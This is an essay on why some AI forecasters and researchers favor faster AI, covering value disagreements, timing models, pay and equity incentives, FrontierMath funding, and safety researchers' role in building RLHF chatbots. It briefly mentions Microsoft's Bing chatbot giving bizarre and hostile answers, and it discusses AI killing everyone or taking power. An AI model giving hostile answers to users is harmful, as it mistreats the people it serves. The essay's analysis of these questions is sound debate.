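Two forecasters can agree on every probability and still disagree about how fast to build AI. Suppose both believe that delaying AGI by ten years would cut the chance that it kills everyone from 5 percent to 3 percent. One of them considers only people alive today. Hundreds of millions of them would die during the delay, many from diseases that AI might have cured, and a 2-point cut in risk may not make up for that. The other forecaster also counts everyone who might be born in later centuries. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so the same cut in risk matters a great deal. More data on chips or training runs would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whose lives to count.

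The forecaster who asks only about the living holds a person-affecting view, on which acts matter for how they affect particular people, often those alive now, and not for how many people will exist. On an impersonal view, a life counts the same whether it is under way today or begins in 500 years. Impersonal views are common in effective altruism, especially among longtermists, who think effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

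### Sevilla's relatives

In April 2025, during the argument over Mechanize, Jaime Sevilla wrote on X that he "selfishly" cared about his family, his friends and himself benefiting from AI. For some of his older relatives, he said, it might matter a lot whether AI-driven growth took off in 10 years or 20. He said he wouldn't endanger them and the rest of the current generation for a small cut in the long-term risk, but that such a decision shouldn't be his alone.

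He would not personally accept a 100-year wait to reduce the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would think seriously about it if the wait made the risk 100 times smaller. He didn't believe anyone faces this choice.

Some effective altruists were disappointed because they regard giving equal weight to everyone's welfare as a core value. Jeff Kaufman replied on the EA Forum that he couldn't recall anyone in the movement saying people should be so impartial that they don't care more about those they love. Sevilla similarly called it normal to care most about one's family, and was frustrated that people expected him to pretend otherwise.

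Another commenter raised a better objection. We let politicians love their mothers but don't want them to give their mothers' interests extra weight when they vote, and people who work on AI may also be imposing risks on strangers. A defender answered that nothing Epoch did could help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else of their age. That answers the charge of favoritism, but it leaves a bias between generations, since people thinking about elderly parents have reason to hurry and those thinking about small children have reason to wait.

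### Barnett on what anyone can predict

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also puts people alive today first, but mainly because nobody can foresee the very long-term effects of speeding AI up or slowing it down. Housing experts disagree about what a policy will do over 20 or 30 years, despite having plenty of data. Almost nobody would accept a ruinous war because someone had calculated that its benefits would outweigh its harms over the next billion years. Barnett wants to judge AI by its foreseeable effects too, which he thinks are faster medical progress and much greater prosperity for billions of people.

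The obvious longtermist answer is that extinction is permanent. Oliver Habryka argued similarly that governments usually can't predict what their policies will do centuries ahead, but they can predict that a country won't recover if everyone in it dies.

Barnett responds that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably keep running, and might build a civilization and spread through space. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but it wouldn't end the future of intelligent life. He also thinks that a peaceful and lawful transfer of power to AIs would probably be good, or at least neutral. He argues that anyone who claims delay helps the far future would have to show that it changes the outcome permanently and doesn't just postpone it.

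This argument works only for someone who would value an AI civilization about as much as a human one. Many people wouldn't. Some doubt that AIs would be conscious, which Barnett considers a confusion, and others want humanity to continue. His rule about prediction also weakens his own case, because a cure for aging, developed by a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist, isn't the sort of near-term effect that housing economists argue about.

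A reader suggested speeding up medical AI while slowing down general systems. Barnett replied that cures depend on factories, supply chains and whole industries as well as discoveries, so specialized tools wouldn't be enough. He thinks general-purpose agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. If he is wrong and specialized tools would be enough, people could have the medicine without most of the risk, and much of the conflict between the living and the unborn would disappear.

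Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI that lowered the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by 1 point. He also doubts that delay would lower the risk much, because aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer through use. They did, but people were still alive to investigate the accidents, which wouldn't be the case after human extinction.

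### What ten years of delay would cost

Barnett's two examples fall on either side of a break-even point that can be estimated from current death rates. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, so over ten years roughly 8 percent of the people now alive would die, or more than 600 million. (Barnett says nearly a billion, which is too high at current death rates.) If AI medicine would have saved all of them, a ten-year delay lowers the average living person's chance of receiving it by about 8 percentage points. A catastrophe that kills everyone would also keep them from receiving it, so for people now alive, the earlier date is worth up to about 8 percentage points of added catastrophe risk.

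That figure depends on several generous assumptions:

- AI medicine arrives as soon as AGI does, reaches everyone, rich or poor, and prevents nearly all deaths.
- The people it saves go on to live for centuries, so the ten ordinary years that everyone gets during a delay hardly matter.
- Medicine without AGI doesn't improve much in the meantime.
- The only way AI goes wrong is by killing everyone.

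The assumption about very long lives matters most. Suppose AI medicine gave each person only 20 more years, on top of an average of 40 remaining. People who died during the delay would lose 20 years each, while the average person would lose 60 in a catastrophe. The break-even point would then drop from 8 points to less than 3.

Counting future people lowers the break-even point much further. Suppose that 100 billion people will be born if humanity survives, roughly as many as have ever lived. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point then saves a billion future lives in expectation, as well as about 80 million present ones. The delay causes more than 600 million deaths, so it breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 points. The ten-year delay that Barnett rejected, which would cut the risk by 1 point, becomes worthwhile. Longtermists often use far larger numbers. Barnett cites an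 estimate that a civilization spread through space could support more than 10²³ lives, which would lower the break-even point to less than a trillionth of a percentage point.

People now alive have an even clearer reason to refuse the 100-year wait in Sevilla's case. Nearly all of them would be dead before AGI arrived, so the 14-point cut in risk would come too late for them. They should refuse even if the wait removed the risk completely. Sevilla's willingness to reconsider is therefore a little odd, because making the 15 percent risk 100 times smaller would leave 0.15 percent instead of 1 percent, a further cut of less than one point. Evidently, either he wasn't doing this calculation or he cares about future people more than his first answer suggests.

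Someone who counts future people should take his deal if more than about 50 billion of them are at stake, counting each person once. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in less than 400 years, so someone who ignored space colonies and cared only about the next few centuries could still choose the long wait. But the calculation treats a bad outcome as extinction, while Sevilla's 15 percent covered any outcome in which AI is bad for humans on balance, and many of those would leave plenty of people alive.

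Counting future generations doesn't always favor delay either. McAleese (2022) pointed out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a safe superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered diseases. Waiting for it prolongs those threats. Delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined.

### Bostrom's timing model

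The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to persuade longtermists that reducing the risk of extinction should come before faster progress. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asked which launch date would be best for people who already exist. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and noted that 170,000 people die every day.

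His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumed that with it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

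A more useful version of the model allows for waiting, during which safety research lowers the risk by some percentage each year but people keep dying. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more expected life than is lost to that year's deaths. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *g*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterward and *g* is the yearly rate at which research shrinks the risk.

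In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom set the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 2.5 percent, because at that constant rate people have an average of 40 years left to live. The actual rate is about a third of that. Death rates start low and climb with age, so a constant rate chosen to match life expectancy greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. The table compares his published results for research that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year with the same calculation at a death rate of 0.8 percent.

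| Risk if launched today | Best wait, 2.5% die each year | Best wait, 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | About 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | About 19 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | About 24 years |

The longest waits in the right-hand column should be a few years shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages. Even so, using the actual death rate instead of Bostrom's lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. His model supports waiting much longer than his surgery comparison suggests.

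The results also depend heavily on whether waiting makes AI safer. If safety research makes no progress, launching immediately is the best choice in Bostrom's basic model, even at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. Anyone who shares Erdil's belief that speed makes no difference to safety, and who counts only people alive today, has a strong case for speed, however dangerous they think AI is. But if people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, the best choice in the same model, still with no safety progress, is never to launch if the risk is 50 percent or more.

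Overall, Bostrom advised moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because researchers would learn most once they had the real system to study. He warned, among other things, that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, and that his analysis didn't by itself support any policy. In the LessWrong discussion, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be one part of a sensible view.

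In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that the model gives no weight to what living people want for future generations. He doubted that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he thought a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from rapid medical progress than most people.

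Bostrom considered that old people might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might want an earlier one for their parents, and he guessed that these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of wishes about relatives who are alive today, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity should carry on, which is a preference of existing people even though it concerns people who don't exist yet.

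### Which came first, the values or the work?

It is hard to tell how long Sevilla has held these values, because his remarks about his family come from 2025, three years after he helped found Epoch. He may well have felt that way all along, since most people do. The only change he has described is in his view of the risk. The simplest reading is that his values stayed the same, and that they led him to favor faster AI once his estimate of the risk had fallen far enough.

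Barnett left a longer written record. In April 2024, a year before Mechanize launched, he listed his unusual views about AI risk in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he had started in 2020. He said these views made him more optimistic about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation. Someone who knew the founders' writing said all three held this outlook before they started the company. It is less clear whether Barnett held it before he began forecasting. When a critic confronted him with a gloomier comment from about two years earlier, he agreed that his views had changed on both factual and moral questions, though by less than the critic supposed. He made the moral case most fully nine months after the launch.

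Barnett's case also doesn't clearly show a difference in values. He says he hasn't disregarded future generations, and much of his argument consists of factual claims about what people can predict and whether delay would make AI safer. He might change his mind if those claims turned out to be false.

Many people who put the living first want to slow down. One commenter on Bostrom's paper, who put the chance of AI ruin well above 50 percent, said that effective altruists shouldn't concede the person-affecting view to the accelerationists, because even Bostrom's model supports waiting several years under a wide range of assumptions. Age also matters. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1 percent chance of dying in the next ten years, so purely for their own sake, they should accept a ten-year delay that lowers the risk of AI ruin by one percentage point.

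Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be wise for humanity as a whole. This difference in values is real, and it can explain why Sevilla and many of his critics disagreed despite seeing similar risks. But caring most about the people around you is one of the most common values, and very few people who hold it have started a company to automate all work, so the value alone doesn't explain that choice.

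## How much do money and careers explain?

Money might explain why a few of the people who want AI sooner start companies to speed it up. People who know how to measure and forecast AI can earn several times as much by helping to build it. The difference in pay is easy to document, but its effect on anyone's beliefs isn't, because people will take the same job whether they honestly think AI should come sooner or have talked themselves into thinking so.

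### What the two careers pay

In 2024 Epoch advertised a job, apparently leading its work on a mathematics benchmark, at $200,000 a year. That is a good salary almost everywhere outside AI companies. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025. That is more than seven times the annual Epoch salary, not including OpenAI wages.

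Anthropic's figures are similar. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the company's staff costs at $107,000 per worker per month, or about $1.3 million a year, though not all of that reaches employees as pay. In November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for its stock-market debut. At that price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), stock awards averaged about $43.9 million per worker across some 5,300 workers.

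That average is before tax and before subtracting what employees must pay to turn options into shares. Individual fortunes also vary widely. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reported that at least 400 early hires stood to be worth $100 million or more.

In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and by November 2026 it was heading for a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody choosing a job in April 2025 could count on a rise that large. But anyone at Epoch could see that AI companies paid better, and a forecaster who expected AI to take over much of the world's work had more reason than most people to think the shares would rise. Aschenbrenner's investment firm invests based on a forecast of this kind.

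People who stay worried about AI can earn the same pay. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many safety researchers, who also receive stock. If stock reliably turned people into advocates of acceleration, few of these companies' employees would still be worried, but many are. Critics reply that these employees worry in ways that suit their own interests. Researchers who enjoy machine learning and work at an AI company often conclude that doing that work there is the best way to make AI safe, and seldom that the company should stop.

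### What Mechanize was worth

Mechanize announced on April 24, 2026, a year after its launch, that it had raised $9.1 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* puts the company's valuation at $500 million, including the new money, and lists the investors as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot. But SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) attributes the $9.1 million to a group including Friedman, Collison and Patel, who had backed the company from the start, so the total may include earlier investments.

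If all the money came in at the $500 million valuation, it bought less than 2 percent of the company. The founders, their staff and earlier backers would have kept the rest, in proportions that aren't public. A 10 percent stake would have been worth $50 million on paper. But the fact that a few investors were willing to buy a small share at that price doesn't mean anyone would have paid $500 million for the whole company.

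In August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, over three times the April valuation. Dina cautioned that the terms could still change, and Google's final payment has not been disclosed.

Earlier deals don't narrow the range much. According to Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026), Google's parent paid Contextual AI $80 million to $90 million in a similar arrangement and $2.4 billion in license fees in its deal with the coding startup Windsurf. 新浪网 noted that Google prefers such arrangements partly because it gets the people and the technology without the antitrust review that a merger would bring.

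All of these prices came after the founders had made their choice. In April 2025 they had a plan, a few well-known investors and a market that Barnett and colleagues called "absurdly large" in the launch announcement. Most startups fail, so someone who only wanted to be well paid could have taken a much less risky job at an established AI company, although founding a company offered a larger possible payoff and more control over the work. How much money tempted the founders depends on what they could reasonably have expected to make at the time, which nobody outside the company knows.

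### Why AI companies want people who measure AI

The same tasks and grader can serve as a benchmark if the developer publishes the model's score, or as an RL environment if the developer uses the score to train the model.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment startups for Epoch's newsletter. One startup employee said customers wanted environments for training perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. Developers can also save a model's successful attempts and train other models to imitate them.

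Designing tasks for testing models is hard in the same ways as designing them for training. A task that every model fails, or every model passes, is no use for comparing models. It is no use for training either, because this kind of training works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. Some of the people interviewed wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time before training on a task, and one suggested dropping the task once the model succeeded about 70 percent of the time. The grader also has to be hard to cheat. One researcher thought the people best at this work were probably those who had created benchmarks "that actually get used."

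Such people were scarce, and the market was growing quickly. Most tasks sold for $200 to $2,000, and contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Buyers paid four or five times as much for exclusive use of a task. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Forecasting has commercial uses too, because a supplier needs to know what developers will want next year. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per training task. They started from Epoch's finding that models' output while working on a task was getting about five times longer each year, and expected an attempt to reach 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens,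 that costs $7.50. A model might make 64 attempts at each task, costing $480, and the developer might reuse the task in five training runs, bringing the total to $2,400. They argued that a developer spending that much on computing would be foolish to skimp on the task itself.

The $15 is a retail price, so it overstates the cost unless the developer could have sold all that computing power to customers. The calculation also doesn't show how much a more expensive task improves the model. Still, the forecast resembles Epoch's work, with an assumption stated at every step. It ends with an invitation to apply for a job at Mechanize, whose founders were predicting that their customers would pay more for what they sold. They may well have been right, but readers should check such a prediction more carefully than one from somebody with nothing to sell.

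### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch had received money from an AI company before Mechanize existed. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 percent of them, while earlier models had solved at most 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that many of the mathematicians hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

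In January 2025, Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, whose solutions Epoch would keep. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

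The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it, but Epoch told only some of them. Besiroglu, who responded publicly for Epoch, called this a mistake and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open from the start.

OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Critics said the promise didn't address the main danger. A company that can run a good test whenever it likes can try hundreds of small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score, without training on the questions. If Epoch had kept the problems to itself, OpenAI would have received scores only for the models it submitted. One defender accepted that the benchmark might speed AI up a little but thought informing the public was worth it.

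Epoch said it had approached several potential funders before agreeing to terms with OpenAI. A LessWrong reader estimated from Epoch's job postings that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which a large foundation could easily have afforded. Because OpenAI funded the benchmark, it owned the problems, and Epoch disclosed the funding later than it otherwise would have. No evidence has emerged that the funding changed Epoch's conclusions about AI.

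Benchmark work brought Epoch's staff closer to the industry. Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath and later invested in Mechanize. Nobody has shown that funding the pilot led to the investment, but such work regularly introduces nonprofit researchers to people who can finance a company. Those introductions may be worth more than a higher salary to someone considering a startup.

### Gain, motivated reasoning or honest belief

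During the argument over Mechanize in 2025, a commenter on the EA Forum described three possibilities. The founders might think the company was bad for the world but be running it for their own benefit. They might think it was good, but only because of motivated reasoning, which means believing something partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. Or they might have concluded that it was good through ordinary reasoning. The commenter doubted the first two because the founders had been skeptical of the usual safety arguments for some time.

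If the founders were acting against their own judgment, their private statements should contradict their public ones. No old messages or recollections from friends have come out that show them worrying about the risks they dismissed in public. Barnett complained that Holly Elmore had called him a "sellout" as well as a traitor, but a sellout gives up principles he once held, and Barnett had argued against slowing AI down for at least two years before the launch. His employer at the time depended heavily on a foundation that was spending money to reduce AI risk, so if money had been shaping his opinions then, it should have made him sound more worried.

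Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out because the person doing it is sincere. The best evidence of it would be a change of view soon after someone acquired a stake, with no new facts to explain it. A double standard would also count, such as accepting weak evidence that AI is safe while demanding proof that it is dangerous. So would revising forecasts faster when the news is good for their company than when it is bad.

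The founders' record on these points is mixed. Erdil published a median forecast of 20 years for automating remote work nine days after launching a company to automate it, which would be an odd way to excite investors. Besiroglu said in advance what would change his mind about timing. But a long timeline also made speeding up AI look less dangerous, and none of the founders seems to have published a new estimate since AI began improving faster than Erdil expected. Either motivated reasoning or the demands of running a startup could explain why.

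People who sincerely favor faster AI should have said so before they had anything to gain from it. Others with the same evidence and no stake should sometimes reach the same conclusion, and believers should keep their view even when it goes against their interests. Barnett meets the first test, but Erdil and Besiroglu made their fullest statements when the company must already have been in preparation. Sevilla's support for faster AI counts in their favor on the second test, since he didn't join the company.

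The three possibilities can also occur in sequence. Someone can form a view honestly, then defend it for longer than the evidence warrants because 35 people's jobs have come to depend on it. In that case, a founder's essays from 2023 are better evidence of what persuaded him than his essays from late 2025. One of Mechanize's investors defended the company in the same forum debate and disclosed the investment, so readers could take his financial interest into account too.

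### How a stake bends judgment

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995). One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a small cash bonus for coming close, and then the two had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's decision applied.

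All the pairs read the same file, but half learned their roles before reading it and half afterward. Among the students who already knew their roles, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 72 percent of pairs settled. Among those who learned their roles afterward, the gap fell to about $7,000 and 94 percent settled. The students had good reason to guess accurately, but knowing their side affected how they read the evidence.

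The bias depended on when people gained a stake, which helps the founders' case somewhat. They studied AI for years before they had a company to defend, much like the students who read the file before they had a side. But those students still showed some bias once they had one. The founders also kept reading after they launched Mechanize, and most of the evidence about modern AI agents has appeared since then.

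The experiment differs from their situation in other ways. The researchers assigned roles at random, while the founders chose theirs, so the results can't show whether people with certain beliefs seek out certain jobs. The students played for a few dollars over an afternoon. They also knew that a judge had settled the case, whereas no one will soon learn the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so there is more room for wishful thinking about AI. A safety researcher whose job exists because AI is dangerous also has a stake, even if it pays less, so the finding applies to both sides.

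A later study by some of the same researchers found a partial remedy. When they asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. Erdil did something like this when he admitted that his arguments against an intelligence explosion weren't very strong. The founders' November 2025 essay against Yudkowsky and Soares contains many fewer such admissions.

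Medicine offers evidence from scientists with money at stake. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favorable results about 27 percent more often and drew favorable conclusions about 34 percent more often. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

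Most of the usual measures of trial quality didn't explain the difference. Companies can influence results in ways these measures miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak rival or publishing only the trials that went well. They may also sponsor drugs they already have good reason to think will work. The review therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to bias. It also compared studies rather than the private opinions of the people who ran them.

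The review is most relevant to AI research that a company pays for or that a supplier publishes about its own market, such as FrontierMath or the founders' forecast of task prices. Readers of such work have reason to ask which questions the researchers chose and which results they left out, even when every number is correct. The review is a poor guide to Barnett's 2023 forum posts, which no company sponsored.

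### People who turned money down

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. To keep the stock he had already earned, he had to sign an agreement that barred him from criticizing the company. He refused, expecting to lose stock worth about $1.7 million, which he said was roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned stock, so he apparently kept his.

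Others gave up less. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023, at 75, to speak about the dangers of AI without considering how his comments would affect Google. Miles Brundage left a senior policy job at OpenAI in 2024 and gave several reasons, including that it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working there and that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

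Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. Nor does it show that people who keep their stock are insincere, since most people with families would find it very hard to give up 85 percent of what they own, whatever they believed. His case does show that having OpenAI stock for two years doesn't always change a person's mind, because he arrived worried and left more worried.

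Fore reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. A founder with $10 billion would still have $2 billion left, so the pledge hardly removes the personal incentive. It may even add an unselfish one, because a founder who expects to do a great deal of good with the other $8 billion has another reason to want the share price to rise, and may find that reason easier to act on than greed.

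Among people who favor faster AI, Sevilla is the closest parallel to Kokotajlo. He has said that he had chances to join major AI companies but stayed at Epoch because he thought the work there did more good. He presumably gave up a great deal of money by staying, and he still thinks AI should arrive sooner.

### Opinions and companies

The evidence counts against the idea that the founders support faster AI because of investors' money. Barnett did not become more supportive of faster AI when investors appeared, and nobody has found an earlier statement from Erdil or Besiroglu that contradicts what they said in 2025.

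The founders' conduct changed when they moved from nonprofit research to a startup, and money could have caused that without changing their beliefs. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI forecasters sincerely think AI should come sooner. Investors offer to back a company that would speed it up, and three of the 10 accept. None of the 100 has changed their mind, but a company now has dozens of engineers working to automate software development. The other 90 have to rely on donors, because slowing AI down earns investors nothing.

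This version of the money explanation fits the dates better than the idea that money bought people's opinions. It also explains why so few people who share the founders' outlook have started companies, which takes investors and a willingness to take risks as well as belief. But it is hard to test. The founders had also concluded that AI needed better training tasks, so they might have tried to make them on nonprofit salaries if no investor had been interested. The closest thing to a control group is one person, Sevilla, who held similar views and turned the money down.

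## What did working close to fast-moving AI do to them?

Mechanize's founders said openly that they wanted AI sooner. Many safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic said they wanted to make AI safe and then helped build the language models and training methods behind today's chatbots. One explanation is that working close to rapid progress changed what they wanted, or what they could admit to wanting.

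Working close to fast-moving AI could lead people who worried about it to help build it, in three ways. People who see early that AI will be powerful also see which chips, ideas and jobs will matter, and may not want to leave them to someone else. People who measure an ability in models learn why models fail at it, which is often most of what an engineer needs to know to improve it. And people whose friendships, pay and reputation depend on an AI laboratory may find it hard to voice some criticisms, and may eventually have trouble even thinking of them.

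Measurement caused this problem even outside the laboratories. In early 2023 Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed why language models did badly at long tasks. The group noticed that models had nowhere to keep notes, as a person would on paper, and that better software around a model would help. Its members realized they had drawn up a list of improvements while discussing weaknesses, and decided not to publish it. Safety tests can have the same drawback. *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, reported that scores on about half of those it examined were closely correlated with models' general ability. A developer could raise those scores just by making its models more capable.

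### From safety research to chatbots

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) is the fullest insider account of how safety researchers came to build language models. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. Much of his history concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced in 2017. In RLHF, people compare two of a model's attempts at a task and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model to produce whatever the second scores highly. Christiano hoped to build on this with methods in which AI helps people judge work too hard for them to check alone.

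The researchers wanted to try the method on models that could hold a useful conversation. Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI safety researcher, recalled that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and decided to make them stronger. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia chips, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

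In 2021 John Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about safety joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web." The question-and-answer format and training on human feedback already existed, and OpenAI left out the unreliable browsing.

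Irving had moved to DeepMind in 2019, when few people there were interested in language models, and he urged his colleagues to catch up with OpenAI. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said he had expected learning from human feedback to fail because it seemed too easy, but that it turned out to be necessary for a real chatbot. Anthropic's first paper presented a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a direct attempt to solve alignment, which meant its researchers first had to build the assistant they wanted to align.

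Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic built larger language models and then trained them with human feedback. Ngo thinks someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same. But one small group's reasoning may explain all three cases, because Irving brought the plan from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had worked on it at OpenAI.

### How much sooner did AI arrive because of this?

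Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work soon after ChatGPT's release. He argued that nobody can properly study how training on human feedback fails until someone has made it work, and that more ambitious methods need the same techniques. He thought the harm was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

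Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He said that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT did as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because the public could easily talk to it. He thought people would have noticed how good these models were by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before.

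Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly toward AGI and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft. Neither could check his figure, and both wrote before most of the boom. According to Ngo, AI investment accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

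The evidence on imitation counts somewhat against Christiano. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But the small model had also learned by imitation, and its training may have fitted it too closely to its raters' tastes. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently launched in 2023 without RLHF, gave some bizarre and hostile answers. Christiano thought critics had a better argument in the fact that people worried about safety had helped train large language models at all.

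### Finding reasons for work they wanted to do

Ngo calls it "pessimization" when people tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals. He complains that researchers who had promised to advance safety faster than capabilities did a great deal for capabilities, and he says nobody should trust such people with much power until they explain what went wrong. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

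Ngo blames a style of argument in which a researcher asks what difference one more project would make, given what everyone else is likely to do. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always imagine one in which the project helps, and the temptation to do so is strongest when the project also brings money or influence. Ngo includes himself, writing that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, though he expects that most people who joined earlier cared less about prestige. He also found that he had once downvoted a post about the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He now calls this habit "flinching" from criticism of powerful people.

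Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 described more explicit pressure. The company advised researchers to answer questions about existential risk by calling such talk science-fiction alarmism, and then to steer the conversation toward health or climate. Relaxing this advice took months of internal lobbying. The advice explains why researchers kept quiet in public, but they may still have worried in private.

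Ngo's admission is good evidence about his own motives but weaker evidence about his colleagues'. One reader pointed out that his criticism of the field has brought him status, so he too may be following incentives. He has corrected parts of his account. He had cited OpenAI's publication of its scaling laws as a sign that Amodei wouldn't hold back results that sped up AI, but withdrew the point after readers told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months.

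Ngo also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper on human feedback, in which Christiano's team measured how the method breaks down when pushed too hard. Ngo said this moved him a little toward seeing the research as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. Yudkowsky didn't work at OpenAI and had no reason to flatter it, so the research's appeal wasn't limited to people under the company's influence.

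### Replies to Ngo

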